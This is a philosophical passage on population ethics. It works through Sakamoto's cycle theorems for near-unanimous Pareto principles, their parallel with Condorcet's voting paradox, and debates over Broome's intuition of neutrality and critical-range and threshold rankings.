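Broome objects to Suppes dominance as a standard of efficiency because how well off people are depends on their innate nature as well as their circumstances. Suppose high emissions lead to (50, 60, ∅) and cutting emissions leads to (50, ∅, 55). The third person has a cleaner atmosphere and just as many goods as the second would have had, but is innately gloomier. The outcome with high emissions then Suppes-dominates the other, even though emissions make life worse for whoever is alive.

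One could say that the emissions had a good side effect, since they led to a more cheerful person being born. Broome accepts this description but thinks we still need a way to say that emissions are harmful, other things being equal, and Suppes dominance doesn't provide one. If the third person really is at 55, the cleaner outcome does contain less welfare, so this objection doesn't show that the ranking is wrong about welfare, but it does show that the ranking mixes the effects of a policy with the luck of who is born.

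Broome thinks innate misery is unlikely to outweigh better conditions. But dominance has to hold at every place in the list, so a single person can prevent it. If the unhappiest person in the cleaner future is worse off than the unhappiest person in the other, the cleaner future doesn't dominate, even if billions of others are far better off.

### Comparing levels and counting people

Like anonymity, matching different people requires comparing their welfare. If we add 50 to every number on the first child's scale, Clare's options become 90 and 80 instead of 40 and 80, and the ranking reverses.

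The comparison needed is fairly modest, though. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, distinguish comparing people's levels of welfare from comparing their gains and losses. Suppes dominance requires only comparisons of levels, while ranking outcomes for a fixed population by total welfare requires only comparisons of gains and losses. Suppes imagines an arbitrator who ranks four trips, from best to worst, as Hawaii, Florida, New York and Chicago. If one person could go to Hawaii or New York and the other to Florida or Chicago, the combination of Hawaii and Florida is better than New York and Chicago. But the arbitrator can't use this ranking to compare Hawaii and Chicago with New York and Florida, because that would require knowing how much better one trip is than another.

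The other limit is that both outcomes must contain the same number of people, because one extra person, at any level of welfare, makes a one-for-one pairing impossible. Parfit noted in the 1980s that choices that change who exists usually also change how many people exist. He later argued that we usually can't predict whether an act will raise or lower the number, and that we may ignore effects we can't predict. That may be reasonable for a small decision, but not for a policy meant to change the birth rate. Parfit (2004), in *Postscript*, hoped at least to confine the impossibility results of population ethics to choices that affect how many people exist.

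### Birth dates and lengths of life

Anonymity and Pareto indifference together imply that nothing matters except the pattern of welfare levels. Someone might think it also matters when people live, or for how long. In *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) allow for this with a weaker principle, conditional Pareto indifference. It requires two outcomes to be equally good only if the same people exist in both, with the same lifetime welfare, birth dates and lifespans.

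A ranking that satisfies this weaker principle can treat a forty-year life and an eighty-year life differently even if both have a lifetime welfare of 50. It can also give less weight to people born later. Blackorby and colleagues keep a form of anonymity in which people who trade places exchange their birth dates and lengths of life along with their welfare. Under some further conditions, the ranking must order futures by the sum of a value h(u, s, l) for each person, where u is lifetime welfare, s is the birth date and l is the length of life.

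The paper itself rejects such rankings. Suppose a person's weight halves with each period that their birth is delayed. Someone with welfare 20 who is born one period late counts for 10, while the same person with welfare 11, born on time, counts for 11. The second outcome therefore ranks higher, although it is worse for that person and better for nobody. With a less extreme weighting the loss would be smaller, but some such loss would always rank as an improvement.

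Blackorby and colleagues answer the objection that nobody could have been born a whole period earlier by pointing out that pregnancies vary in length. Birth dates can therefore vary a little, which they say is enough for their results. But if a different birth date means a different person, strong Pareto can't rule out birth-date weights, because anyone who exists in both outcomes has the same birth date in each. To rule them out, we would have to compare the person at 11 with a different person at 20 who is born later. Blackorby and colleagues propose doing this with a principle that combines Pareto with anonymity for populations of the same size, and they note that it resembles Suppes's principle.

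## A cycle from near-unanimous agreement

Someone who doesn't want to compare different people's welfare might go back to comparing each person only with themselves, but require more people to be better off. In Temkin's cycle, only one person out of three is better off at each step, so it is not very surprising that a principle requiring so little agreement leads to a cycle. Sakamoto asks what happens if nearly everyone has to be better off.

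His principle, minimal almost weak Pareto, applies to a fixed group of n possible people, where n is at least 2. One outcome is better than another if all but one of these people are better off in it and the remaining person is either not worse off or missing from one of the outcomes. With n = 3, the principle ranks (5, 3, 1) above (4, 2, ∅), because the first two people are better off and the third doesn't exist in the second outcome. It doesn't rank (5, ∅, 1) against (4, 2, ∅), because only one person exists in both.

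The principle is "minimal" because it has to hold for only one group, which could have three members or ten billion. If it held for groups of every size, it could be applied repeatedly to remove people one at a time. In a group of three, (10.1, 10.1, ∅) would be better than (10, 10, 10), and in a group of two, (10.2, ∅) would be better than (10.1, 10.1). By transitivity, one person at 10.2 would then be better than three people at 10, as under A-dominance. Sakamoto's restriction blocks the second step, so the principle never compares populations that differ by more than one person.

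His first theorem is that no acyclic ranking satisfies even this principle, whatever n is. The theorem doesn't assume completeness, transitivity or any comparison between people. It also rules out principles that require fewer people to gain, since those principles imply all the same judgments.

### Six outcomes

For n = 3, the proof needs six outcomes.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
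|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | ∅ |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | ∅ | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F | ∅ | 4 | 2 |

According to the principle, each outcome is better than the next, and F is better than A:

- A is better than B: person 1 has 5 instead of 4, person 2 has 3 instead of 2, and person 3 is missing from B.
- B is better than C: person 1 has 4 instead of 3, person 2 has 2 instead of 1, and person 3 is missing from B.
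- C is better than D: person 1 has 3 instead of 2, person 3 has 5 instead of 4, and person 2 is missing from D.
- D is better than E: person 1 has 2 instead of 1, person 3 has 4 instead of 3, and person 2 is missing from D.
- E is better than F: person 2 has 5 instead of 4, person 3 has 3 instead of 2, and person 1 is missing from F.
- F is better than A: person 2 has 4 instead of 3, person 3 has 2 instead of 1, and person 1 is missing from F.

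Each person goes through the same sequence, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, ∅, and then restarts at 5. They start at different points, so only one of them disappears or returns at any step, and the principle ignores that person.

The same construction works for any number n of possible people, using 2n outcomes and 2n − 1 welfare levels. In the first outcome, person 1 has welfare 2n − 1, person 2 has 2n − 3, and so on down to person n, who has 1. With a thousand possible people, 999 are better off at every step.

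Sakamoto also gives a version with four people, two of them labelled "present" and two "future".

| Outcome | Present: person 1 | Present: person 2 | Future: person 3 | Future: person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | ∅ |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | ∅ | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | ∅ | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | ∅ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Three of the four people are better off in each outcome than in the next, and three are better off in the eighth than in the first. The labels are misleading. "Present" has to mean that persons 1 and 2 would live in the earlier of two periods, both after the choice. They can't already be alive when someone makes the choice, because person 2 is missing from the fifth outcome and person 1 from the seventh.

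The cycle can't occur if even one member of the group exists in every outcome. That person's welfare could never rise along the chain, so it would have to stay constant to end where it began. They would then be the exception at every step, so everyone else would have to lose each time, and the chain couldn't return to its start. A government that follows this principle will therefore never cycle among options that all contain the people now alive, provided the group includes at least one of them. Golosov and colleagues relied on founders in a similar way. The principle still fails as a general account of which outcomes are better, since such an account has to cover histories that differ from the beginning.

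Sakamoto suggests traffic and public health policies, which affect how many people die, as examples of choices between populations of different sizes. But someone who dies in an accident has existed, so they have a lifetime welfare level, perhaps a low one, rather than ∅.

### How good the missing life is

An obvious objection is that the principle's rankings don't depend on how good the added or removed life is. It ranks B above C, although C contains someone at 5 and nobody in B has more than 4. It ranks A above B whether or not a life at 1 is worth living. If 1 represents a life of misery, one might well deny that A is better.

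Suppose, then, that we apply the principle only when all the lives are good. We can replace each level k in the table with 80 + k/10:

- A = (80.5, 80.3, 80.1)
- B = (80.4, 80.2, ∅)
- C = (80.3, 80.1, 80.5)
- D = (80.2, ∅, 80.4)
- E = (80.1, 80.5, 80.3)
- F = (∅, 80.4, 80.2)

All six judgments still hold, because they depend only on the order of each person's welfare levels. The band can be as narrow as we like, and even the 1,999 levels needed for a thousand people fit between 80 and 81. Sakamoto expects people to disagree about quite a wide range of lives anyway. He cites lawsuits over wrongful birth, the standards for permitting euthanasia, and disabled people who regard their own lives as precious when others might not.

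The narrow band makes some of the judgments look worse, though. B is better than C because two people gain a tenth of a unit each, even though C contains a third person with an excellent life. Anyone who thinks adding such a life is good will probably rank C above B, and anyone who thinks it is bad will probably rank B above A. To accept all six judgments, one has to think that adding an excellent life is neither good enough nor bad enough to outweigh a tenth of a unit for each of two other people.

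The objection is right that the principle ignores something important, but excluding bad lives doesn't fix it. The cycle only requires comparing ∅ with two welfare levels, the one a person has just before disappearing and the higher one they have on returning. The cycle still arises if existence at both levels is incomparable with non-existence.

### The parallel with voting

If we take out B, D and F, the remaining outcomes contain the same three people, and each divides nine units of welfare among them: A = (5, 3, 1), C = (3, 1, 5) and E = (1, 5, 3). Person 1 ranks them A, C, E. Person 2 ranks them E, A, C, and person 3 ranks them C, E, A. Two of the three people prefer A to C, two prefer C to E, and two prefer E to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, which Hedden uses in *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion* to show that majority rule can produce cycles.

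In the voting cycle, somebody objects at every step. Person 3 has a welfare of 1 in A and 5 in C, so they have a strong reason to vote against A. Sakamoto's cycle avoids this objection by placing B between A and C. Person 3 doesn't exist in B, so the principle ranks A above B, and B above C, without any objection. By transitivity, A would be better than C, even though person 3 exists in both and is four units worse off in A.

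With n voters and n options, the same kind of cycle can arise even if a proposal needs the support of all but one voter. *Computability of simple games* (2007) states a theorem, proved by Nakamura in 1979, that explains why. A voting rule is sure to avoid cycles if and only if there are fewer options than the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Under an all-but-one rule, each winning coalition leaves out at most one voter, so it takes n of them to have no member in common, and the rule is sure to avoid cycles when there are fewer than n options.

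Under Sakamoto's principle, a cycle needs more outcomes, at least 2n, because everyone has to be missing at least once, each absence affects two comparisons, and the principle allows only one exception per comparison. If the group has ten billion members, nobody choosing among a few policies will run into a cycle. Sakamoto nevertheless thinks that cycles under supermajority rules are a more serious problem than people usually expect, because preferences that produce them are easy to construct when the options are economic allocations. In the example above, moving from C to A takes four units from person 3 and gives two to each of the others.

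Hájek and Rabinowicz have used a similar structure to explain the appeal of the repugnant conclusion, as Hedden describes. The example is a sequence of populations, each ten times as large as the one before, with welfare at 95% of the previous level. The first contains ten billion excellent lives and the last an astronomical number of lives barely worth living. Hájek and Rabinowicz suppose that many rankings of these populations are permissible, and that on each ranking value rises along the sequence except for one sharp drop, which comes at different points on different rankings. At each step, most rankings therefore place the larger population above the one before it, but all of them place the last population below the first.

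Hedden doubts that reasonable rankings have this shape. But Hájek and Rabinowicz call each population only "almost better" than the one before, and think people mistake this for "better". One could say the same about A and B, or B and C. However, some rankings disagree at every step of Hájek and Rabinowicz's sequence, while nobody in Sakamoto's cycle is worse off at any step.

### Individual vetoes

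Sakamoto's third theorem describes what we must give up to have an acyclic ranking. It adds two assumptions, ordinal noncomparability and weak anonymity. Ordinal noncomparability means that the ranking uses only the order of each person's own welfare levels, so stretching or shifting anyone's scale doesn't change the ranking. Weak anonymity means that renaming people in the same way in both outcomes doesn't change how the outcomes compare. Unlike ordinary anonymity, it doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's.

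Suppose a ranking places A above B. By ordinal noncomparability, it can't matter how much persons 1 and 2 gain or how well off person 3 is, and by weak anonymity, it can't matter who the extra person is. So the ranking must also place C above D and E above F. If it places B above C as well, then by the same reasoning it must place D above E and F above A, which completes the cycle. An acyclic ranking can accept judgments like A above B, where everyone but the extra person is better off in the larger population, or judgments like B above C, where everyone but the extra person is better off in the smaller one, but not both.

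Sakamoto describes this as giving every individual a veto, because one person's absence can block a judgment that everyone else's gains support. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) discuss a similar theorem about voting, due to Blau and Deb, in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*. It covers acyclic voting rules that treat all options alike, never count extra support against an option, and compare two options only by how voters rank those two. If there are at least as many options as voters, such a rule gives some voter a veto. That voter blocks results they oppose, whereas the person in Sakamoto's theorem has no preference between the outcomes and blocks the judgment just by existing in only one of them.

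He concludes that such a ranking would compare almost no outcomes, even when nobody's interests conflict. This is too pessimistic, because the theorem rules out only one of the two kinds of judgment. Suppose we call one outcome better than another if it contains everyone in the other and they are all better off, whether or not it also contains extra people. This ranking satisfies all of Sakamoto's assumptions. It can't produce a cycle, because every outcome in the cycle would have to contain the same people, and they can't become worse off at every step and still end up where they started. The ranking places A above B, C above D and E above F, and leaves the other three pairs unranked.

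So Pareto judgments can extend slightly beyond fixed populations without contradiction. Unfortunately, like A-dominance, this ranking places (11, 11, −50) above (10, 10, ∅). Ordinal noncomparability rules out an exception for terrible lives, because the same life can be at −50 on one scale and 50 on another.

### Changing populations or incomparable lives

Sakamoto thinks Pareto should apply only when the same people exist in both outcomes, unless we accept some very strong assumptions. He calls this restricted principle "desperately useless" for evaluating policies that affect future generations. That is a fair description, because many policies change who is born.

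But one of his other examples suggests that changing populations are not the source of the problem. Three talented people could each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist. Each career has a top, middle and low rank, and everyone prefers a higher rank within a career. Nobody can say which of two lives in different careers is better, whatever their ranks.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
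|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scholar, middle | artisan, top | artist, low |
| 2 | scholar, low | artisan, middle | scholar, top |
| 3 | artist, top | artisan, low | scholar, middle |
| 4 | artist, middle | artist, top | scholar, low |
| 5 | artist, low | artist, middle | artist, top |
| 6 | scholar, top | artist, low | artist, middle |

At each step, including the one from the sixth outcome back to the first, two people are better off in the outcome the principle favours, and the third has changed careers. This produces another cycle, even though the same three people exist in every outcome.

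The problem in both cases is the treatment of the last person. Strong Pareto requires that everyone be at least as well off, while Sakamoto's principle requires only that the last person not be worse off. These conditions are equivalent if we can compare any two lives, but not otherwise. In this example, a low-ranking artist is neither worse off than a top-ranking scholar nor at least as well off. Strong Pareto therefore doesn't apply to any of the six steps, and no cycle arises.

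Making existence comparable with non-existence would also stop the original cycle. Suppose non-existence is worth 0 to each person. A is then better than B for all three people, but B is worse than C for person 3, who gets 0 instead of 5, so the principle no longer ranks B above C. Any other value also removes the cycle, because someone who goes from 1 to ∅ and then to 5 must gain at one of those moves, and so must be worse off in the outcome that the principle ranked higher. Any formula that adds up welfare also avoids the cycle, since it gives A, C and E the same total.

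This is evidence that the cycle comes from the idea that existence and non-existence are incomparable, but it doesn't settle whether that idea is mistaken. Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, lists several philosophers who think that existing can be better for someone than never existing, including Holtug, Roberts, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. Many others deny it. Sakamoto objects that assigning a value to non-existence creates serious problems, such as versions of the repugnant conclusion.

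Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, present an argument against incomparability in general. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a small improvement to the artist's life doesn't change that. In one lottery, a coin toss decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In a second lottery, both become artists with the improved life if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. The second lottery seems better for each person, because it replaces a half chance of the artist's life with a half chance of the improved one. Yet none of its possible results is better than any possible result of the first. Tarsney and colleagues count non-existence among the possible "lives", so the argument also bears on whether existence and non-existence are incomparable. They acknowledge that believers in incomparability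 have a natural reply: a lottery can be better even if none of its possible results is.

Nebel thinks that some lives are probably incomparable, and shows that this causes trouble even when the same people exist in both outcomes. In Nebel's example, Cat is a great philosopher, her twin Dana is a great artist, and both have asthma. It would be equally good if they swapped lives, and better if they swapped and neither had asthma. This last outcome is therefore better than the first, but it isn't better for either twin, because each has exchanged one kind of life for another that is incomparable with it. In Sakamoto's cycle, by contrast, nearly everyone gains at each step, but at least one step can't lead to a better outcome.

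If there are incomparable lives, we can't safely rank outcomes just by listing who gains and who loses. This gives even someone who agrees that existence is incomparable with non-existence a reason to reject Sakamoto's principle. But they still have to explain why B isn't better than C, since everyone who exists in both outcomes is better off in B and they deny that existing would have been better for the third person.

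## Why adding people cannot simply be neutral

In both of Sakamoto's cycles, the principle gives no weight to whether the remaining person exists. Many people find this natural. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this idea the intuition of neutrality. More precisely, the intuition is that there is a range of welfare levels at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

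The range has limits. Most people think it would be bad to create someone who will have a life of suffering, and some think it would be good to create someone whose life will go extremely well. The intuition is about which outcomes are better, so it differs from the claim that nobody has a duty to have children.

Broome thinks this intuition explains why governments usually ignore the effects of their policies on population. Saving young people's lives predictably leads to more births, but cost-benefit analyses of safety measures leave those births out. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence measures the benefits of treatments for the health service in years of life adjusted for health. When it assessed in-vitro fertilisation, it gave no value to the resulting children's lives, partly on the grounds that an additional life is not an improvement in health. Broome replies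 that even if a measure of health is the wrong way to value new lives, it doesn't follow that their value is zero.

"Neither better nor worse" could mean that the outcomes are equally good or that they are incomparable. Equal goodness is the simpler reading, but it quickly leads to a contradiction.

### Equally good additions

Suppose one person has a welfare level of 8, and a second person could live at 1, live at 2 or never exist. If 1 and 2 are both in the neutral range, and adding someone in that range leaves an outcome equally good, then:

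- (8, 1) and (8, ∅) are equally good.
- (8, ∅) and (8, 2) are equally good.
- So (8, 1) and (8, 2) are equally good, by transitivity.

But the same two people exist in (8, 1) and (8, 2). The second person is better off in (8, 2) and the first is no worse off, so strong Pareto makes (8, 2) better. Broome concludes that this version of the intuition is false.

The argument works for any two welfare levels, however close, so adding someone can be exactly neutral at one level at most, not across a range. That level may depend on who already exists. If we rank outcomes by average welfare, for example, it is the average of the existing population. As Kuruc and colleagues note, the intuition therefore conflicts with three assumptions that have nothing to do with the value of existence: completeness, transitivity and Pareto for a fixed population.

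One could still reject strong Pareto, for example by ranking outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. Then (3, ∅), (3, 5) and (3, 6) are equally good, because the lowest level in each is 3. Adding someone at 5 and adding them at 6 are both neutral, and no contradiction follows.

### Seven outcomes

Sakamoto's second theorem blocks this escape because it needs only weak Pareto. It replaces his earlier principle with minimal almost Pareto indifference, which again applies to a fixed group of n possible people. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if all but one of these people are as well off in one as in the other, and the remaining person either has the same welfare in both or is missing from at least one. No ranking can satisfy this principle together with weak Pareto and the transitivity of "equally good".

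For n = 3, let u be any welfare level and ε any positive amount.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Change from the previous outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | u | u | |
| 2 | ∅ | u | u | Person 1 disappears |
| 3 | u + ε | u | u | Person 1 returns at u + ε |
| 4 | u + ε | ∅ | u | Person 2 disappears |
| 5 | u + ε | u + ε | u | Person 2 returns at u + ε |
| 6 | u + ε | u + ε | ∅ | Person 3 disappears |
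| 7 | u + ε | u + ε | u + ε | Person 3 returns at u + ε |

Minimal almost Pareto indifference implies that the outcomes before and after each of the six steps are equally good, because each step adds or removes one person and leaves the other two unchanged. By transitivity, outcomes 1 and 7 are then equally good. But all three people exist in both outcomes and each is better off by ε in outcome 7, so weak Pareto implies that outcome 7 is better. With n possible people, the same construction requires 2n + 1 outcomes.

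Outcomes 1 to 3 repeat Broome's argument. By outcome 3, person 1 has gained ε and nobody else has gained or lost anything, so strong Pareto already produces a contradiction. Weak Pareto doesn't rank outcome 3 above outcome 1, because not everyone has gained, so Sakamoto has to repeat the steps for the other two people. If we rank outcomes by the worst-off person, the argument fails at the step from outcome 5 to outcome 6. Person 3 is the only one still at u, so removing them raises the lowest level to u + ε and makes outcome 6 better than outcome 5. This ranking avoids the contradiction only because it doesn't treat person 3's existence as neutral.

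Unlike the steps in Luce's coffee example, the steps in this chain don't have to be small. With u = 2 and ε = 7, six supposedly neutral changes take three people from 2 to 9. Giving up the transitivity of "equally good" would avoid the contradiction, and it would be a smaller concession than in Sakamoto's first theorem, because only one of the judgments ranks one outcome above another (outcome 7 above outcome 1), so there is no cycle of betterness. But it would mean accepting that a series of changes can leave everyone far better off even though none of them makes any difference to how good the outcome is.

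### The critical range

The main reply is to keep Pareto and transitivity and give up completeness. On this view, adding a person in the neutral range makes the new outcome incomparable with the old one, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) defends this view. If (8, ∅) is incomparable with both (8, 1) and (8, 2), that doesn't settle how those two compare with each other, so (8, 2) can still be better than (8, 1).

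We can turn this into a ranking by using the critical-level sum Σ(u − c) with a band of values for c. If two outcomes contain different numbers of people, one is better than the other only if it has the larger sum for every c in the band. If one outcome has the larger sum for some values of c and the other has the larger sum for other values, the outcomes are incomparable. The critical range is the set of welfare levels at which adding a person makes the new outcome incomparable with the original.

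Suppose the band runs from 0 to 10. The sum for (8, ∅) is 8 − c. The table shows how much adding a second person raises or lowers the sum.

| Outcome | Difference from (8, ∅) | At c = 0 | At c = 10 | Compared with (8, ∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 1 − c | 1 | −9 | Incomparable |
| (8, 2) | 2 − c | 2 | −8 | Incomparable |
| (8, 12) | 12 − c | 12 | 2 | Better |
| (8, −3) | −3 − c | −3 | −13 | Worse |

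It is enough to check the two ends of the band, because the difference changes at a constant rate as c rises.

This blocks both arguments. The sum for (8, 2) is 1 larger than the sum for (8, 1) for every c, so the ranking agrees with strong Pareto. In Sakamoto's chain with u = 2 and ε = 7, each outcome is incomparable with the next, and outcome 7 is better than outcome 1 by 21 for every c.

The ranking can still compare many populations of different sizes. Ten people at 50 have a sum of 500 − 10c, and twelve people at 20 have a sum of 240 − 12c. The difference, 260 + 2c, is positive for every c in the band, so the population of ten is better. Sakamoto objects that once we accept incompleteness, it is often unclear how and why two outcomes can be compared. In this example it is clear, but only because the ranking compares different people's welfare, which Sakamoto's setting rules out.

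Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, trace the idea to a 1992 comment by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who were answering Broome's objection that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. They note that outcomes with different numbers of people can never be equally good on this approach, because the two sums can be equal for at most one value of c. They also show that a critical range can't have gaps. If adding someone at 2 and adding someone at 9 both lead to incomparability, so does adding someone at 5. If a life at 5 made the outcome better, a life at 9 would too, and if a life at 5 made it worse, so would a life at 2.

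Several authors had treated two definitions of "better" as equivalent, but the same paper points out that they are equivalent only when the band excludes its endpoints. Suppose the band runs from 0 to 10, endpoints included, and we add someone at exactly 10. The sum stays the same for c = 10 and rises for every other c in the band. If "better" requires a larger sum for every c, the outcomes are incomparable. But if we define "at least as good" as having a sum at least as large for every c, the new outcome is better. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) studies incomplete rankings of this general kind under risk.

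### Swallowing harms and benefits

Broome objects that this isn't neutrality. Suppose the status quo is (8, ∅), and a policy would add a second person at 5 who uses some of the first person's resources, leading to (7, 5). The first person's loss is bad and the addition is supposed to be neutral, so the policy should make things worse overall. But the sum for (7, 5) minus the sum for (8, ∅) is 4 − c, which is positive if c is below 4 and negative if c is above 4. A band from 0 to 10 includes values of c on both sides of 4, so (7, 5) is not worse than (8, ∅), even though the only person who exists in both outcomes is worse off.

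Broome's argument doesn't depend on the formula. (7, 5) is better than (8, 1), because the same people exist in both, total welfare is 12 instead of 9, and there is less inequality. If (8, ∅), where the second person never exists, were better than (7, 5), it would also be better than (8, 1), by transitivity. But a life at 1 is in the neutral range, so adding it doesn't make things worse. Therefore (8, ∅) is not better than (7, 5). Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because adding the second person offsets the harm to the first, whose welfare falls from 8 to 7.

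Adding a person can cancel out a benefit in the same way. The sum for (9, 5) exceeds the sum for (8, ∅) by 6 − c, so these outcomes are also incomparable, even though person 1 is better off in the first. Each person added at 5 can offset a loss of up to 5 units to others, so a thousand of them can offset a loss of up to 5,000. In Rabinowicz's example, two people live at 30 and 40 in one outcome, while in the other both live at 3, and so do a hundred additional people.

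- With c = 1, the sums are 68 for the original two and 204 for the larger population.
- With c = 3, the sums are 64 and 0.

If both values of c are in the band, the outcomes are incomparable, even though the original two people have lost 64 of their 70 units.

The objection also undermines the practice of ignoring added people when evaluating policies. Ignoring the second person means judging (8, ∅) better than (7, 5), which is inconsistent with the intuition itself. Broome applies this to climate change. A policy that slows global warming may save many lives, which is clearly good. But if it also changes the number of people who are born, that change may cancel the benefit. We can't call the policy an improvement until we have evaluated its effect on population.

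### Two senses of neutrality

Rabinowicz replies that the objection relies on an ambiguity in "neutral". In the weaker sense, a change is neutral if, on its own, it makes an outcome neither better nor worse. What Rabinowicz calls strong neutrality also requires that the change never count against other values, so that combining it with a loss is always a change for the worse. Adding someone in the critical range is neutral only in the weaker sense, and he sees no reason to expect it to be strongly neutral.

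This reply is good as far as it goes, but Rabinowicz's definition of strong neutrality rules out a range of strongly neutral levels from the start. The definition implies that if two outcomes are equally good, they remain so after a strongly neutral change to one of them. Since every outcome is as good as itself, a strongly neutral addition would leave an outcome as good as before. The comparison of (8, 1) and (8, 2) shows that this can be true of additions at one level at most.

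But strong neutrality is a large part of what made Narveson's slogan attractive. It would have let us evaluate a policy by its effects on everyone except the people it adds. The version Rabinowicz defends doesn't allow this.

Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own view has much the same consequence. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome argues for a single neutral level but thinks its location is vague. In the example with a hundred extra people, it would then be indeterminate which outcome is better. It's not obvious why this is easier to accept than incomparability, and Broome admits that the practical problem of choosing is equally difficult. He still thinks greedy neutrality is counterintuitive, but he now allows that a correct theory may include it, since every theory of population conflicts with some intuition.

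### Explaining the incomparability

Broome raised two further objections in his book. The first is that calling these outcomes incomparable seems ad hoc. Standard examples of incomparability involve a clash between different kinds of value, such as patriotism and love of one's family. There seems to be no such clash between (8, 1) and (8, ∅), where only people's welfare is at stake.

Rabinowicz answers by analysing value in terms of preferences. One outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If it is permissible to prefer either, the outcomes are on a par, which is one form of incomparability. Suppose one person welcomes additional lives with wellbeing above 3 and another welcomes only those above 8. If both attitudes are permissible, an outcome with an extra person at 5 is on a par with the outcome without them. Qizilbash argues in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*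 that both this account and one based on "rough equality" can meet Broome's objections. Rabinowicz's answer explains how incomparability could arise from a single kind of value, but it assumes that different critical levels are permissible. Someone who thinks that every good life improves the world will deny this.

The other objection concerns vagueness. There is presumably no precise level at which additional lives start to make the world better. Suppose it is unclear whether 10 is in the neutral range, but clear that 5 is. Then it is unclear whether (8, 10) is better than (8, ∅). But it is clear that (8, 10) isn't worse, because it is better than (8, 5), which isn't worse than (8, ∅). Broome thought this combination was impossible because, on his view, if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it must also be unclear whether the second is better than the first. If he is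 right and the neutral range has vague boundaries, no level can clearly be in it.

Rabinowicz rejects this view with an example from the philosopher Erik Carlson. In it, two philosophers are equally good in every respect, except that one has better rhetorical skills. If it is unclear whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher, it is unclear whether the more skilled speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that they are no worse. Similarly, it can be unclear whether adding a person near the top of the range makes a future better, but clear that it doesn't make it worse, so vague boundaries don't rule out a critical range.

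### Thresholds

With a critical range, the swallowing gets worse as the difference in population size grows. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, propose a more general class of rankings, some of which limit this effect. They use a single critical level α, but if two outcomes contain different numbers of people, one may have to beat the other by a margin. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y if and only if

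Σ(u − α) over the people in X − Σ(u − α) over the people in Y ≥ h(k)

Here k is the difference in the number of people and h(k) is the threshold for that difference. The threshold is 0 when k = 0, so total welfare ranks outcomes of the same size. If neither outcome beats the other by at least h(k), they are incomparable. To keep the ranking transitive, the thresholds for going from one population size to another in two steps must add up to at least the threshold for going there directly.

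A critical range is the special case in which the threshold is proportional to k. For example, the band from 0 to 10 is equivalent to α = 5 and h(k) = 5k. Bossert and colleagues also consider a constant threshold, which does not depend on k. The table shows the levels at which adding k equally well-off people leads to incomparability when α = 5.

| People added | Threshold of 5k | Threshold of 5 |
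|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 0 and 10 | Between 0 and 10 |
| 10 | Between 0 and 10 | Between 4.5 and 5.5 |
| 100 | Between 0 and 10 | Between 4.95 and 5.05 |

With the constant threshold, adding one person at 6 gives an outcome that is incomparable with the original, but adding ten people at 6 makes the outcome better, because it raises the sum by 10. A small loss to an existing person can still fail to make the outcome worse. For example, the sums for (8, ∅) and (7, 5) are 3 and 2, and the difference of 1 doesn't reach the threshold. However many people are added at exactly 5, they can only keep a loss of less than 5 from making the outcome worse. With a critical range, each added person can do this for another 5 units of loss.

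Bossert and colleagues show that the choice between these thresholds depends on which other condition one accepts. If copying both outcomes the same number of times should never change how they compare, the threshold has to be proportional. A constant threshold violates this condition because the sum for (8, 7) is only 2 larger than for (8, ∅), so they are incomparable, but with three copies of each the difference is 6, and the larger population is better. If instead adding one more person at α to the larger population should never change the comparison, the threshold has to be constant. A critical range violates this condition. Under it, (8, 11, ∅) is better than (8, ∅, ∅) because the difference of 6 exceeds the threshold of 5. But if the third person exists at 5 in the larger population, the difference is still 6 while the threshold rises to 10, so the outcomes become incomparable.

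With a constant threshold, the smaller population in Rabinowicz's example is better, because the original two people have a sum of 60 and the larger population has a sum of −204. The proportional threshold is 500, which is more than the difference of 264. But a constant threshold doesn't always protect the original two people. If the hundred extra people live at 6 instead of 3, the larger population has a sum of 96 and is better, even though the original two still fall from 30 and 40 to 3. A critical range leaves these outcomes incomparable. With a constant threshold, large additions are hardly ever neutral, and they can outweigh serious harms instead of merely hiding them.

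There is another price. Bossert and colleagues test their rankings against the repugnant conclusion and two other conditions. One is to avoid what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding some people with bad lives can be better than adding others with good lives. The other is the mere-addition principle, according to which adding people with good lives, without affecting anyone else, never makes an outcome worse. If a life at 0 is neutral for the person who lives it and α is positive, these two conditions require h(k) to be at least αk. The critical range from 0 to 10 just meets this requirement. A constant threshold of 5 with α = 5 doesn't:

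- Adding two people at 1 lowers the sum by 8, so it makes the outcome worse although both lives are good.
- Adding one person at −1 lowers the sum by 6, while adding ten people at 1 lowers it by 40, so adding the one bad life is better.

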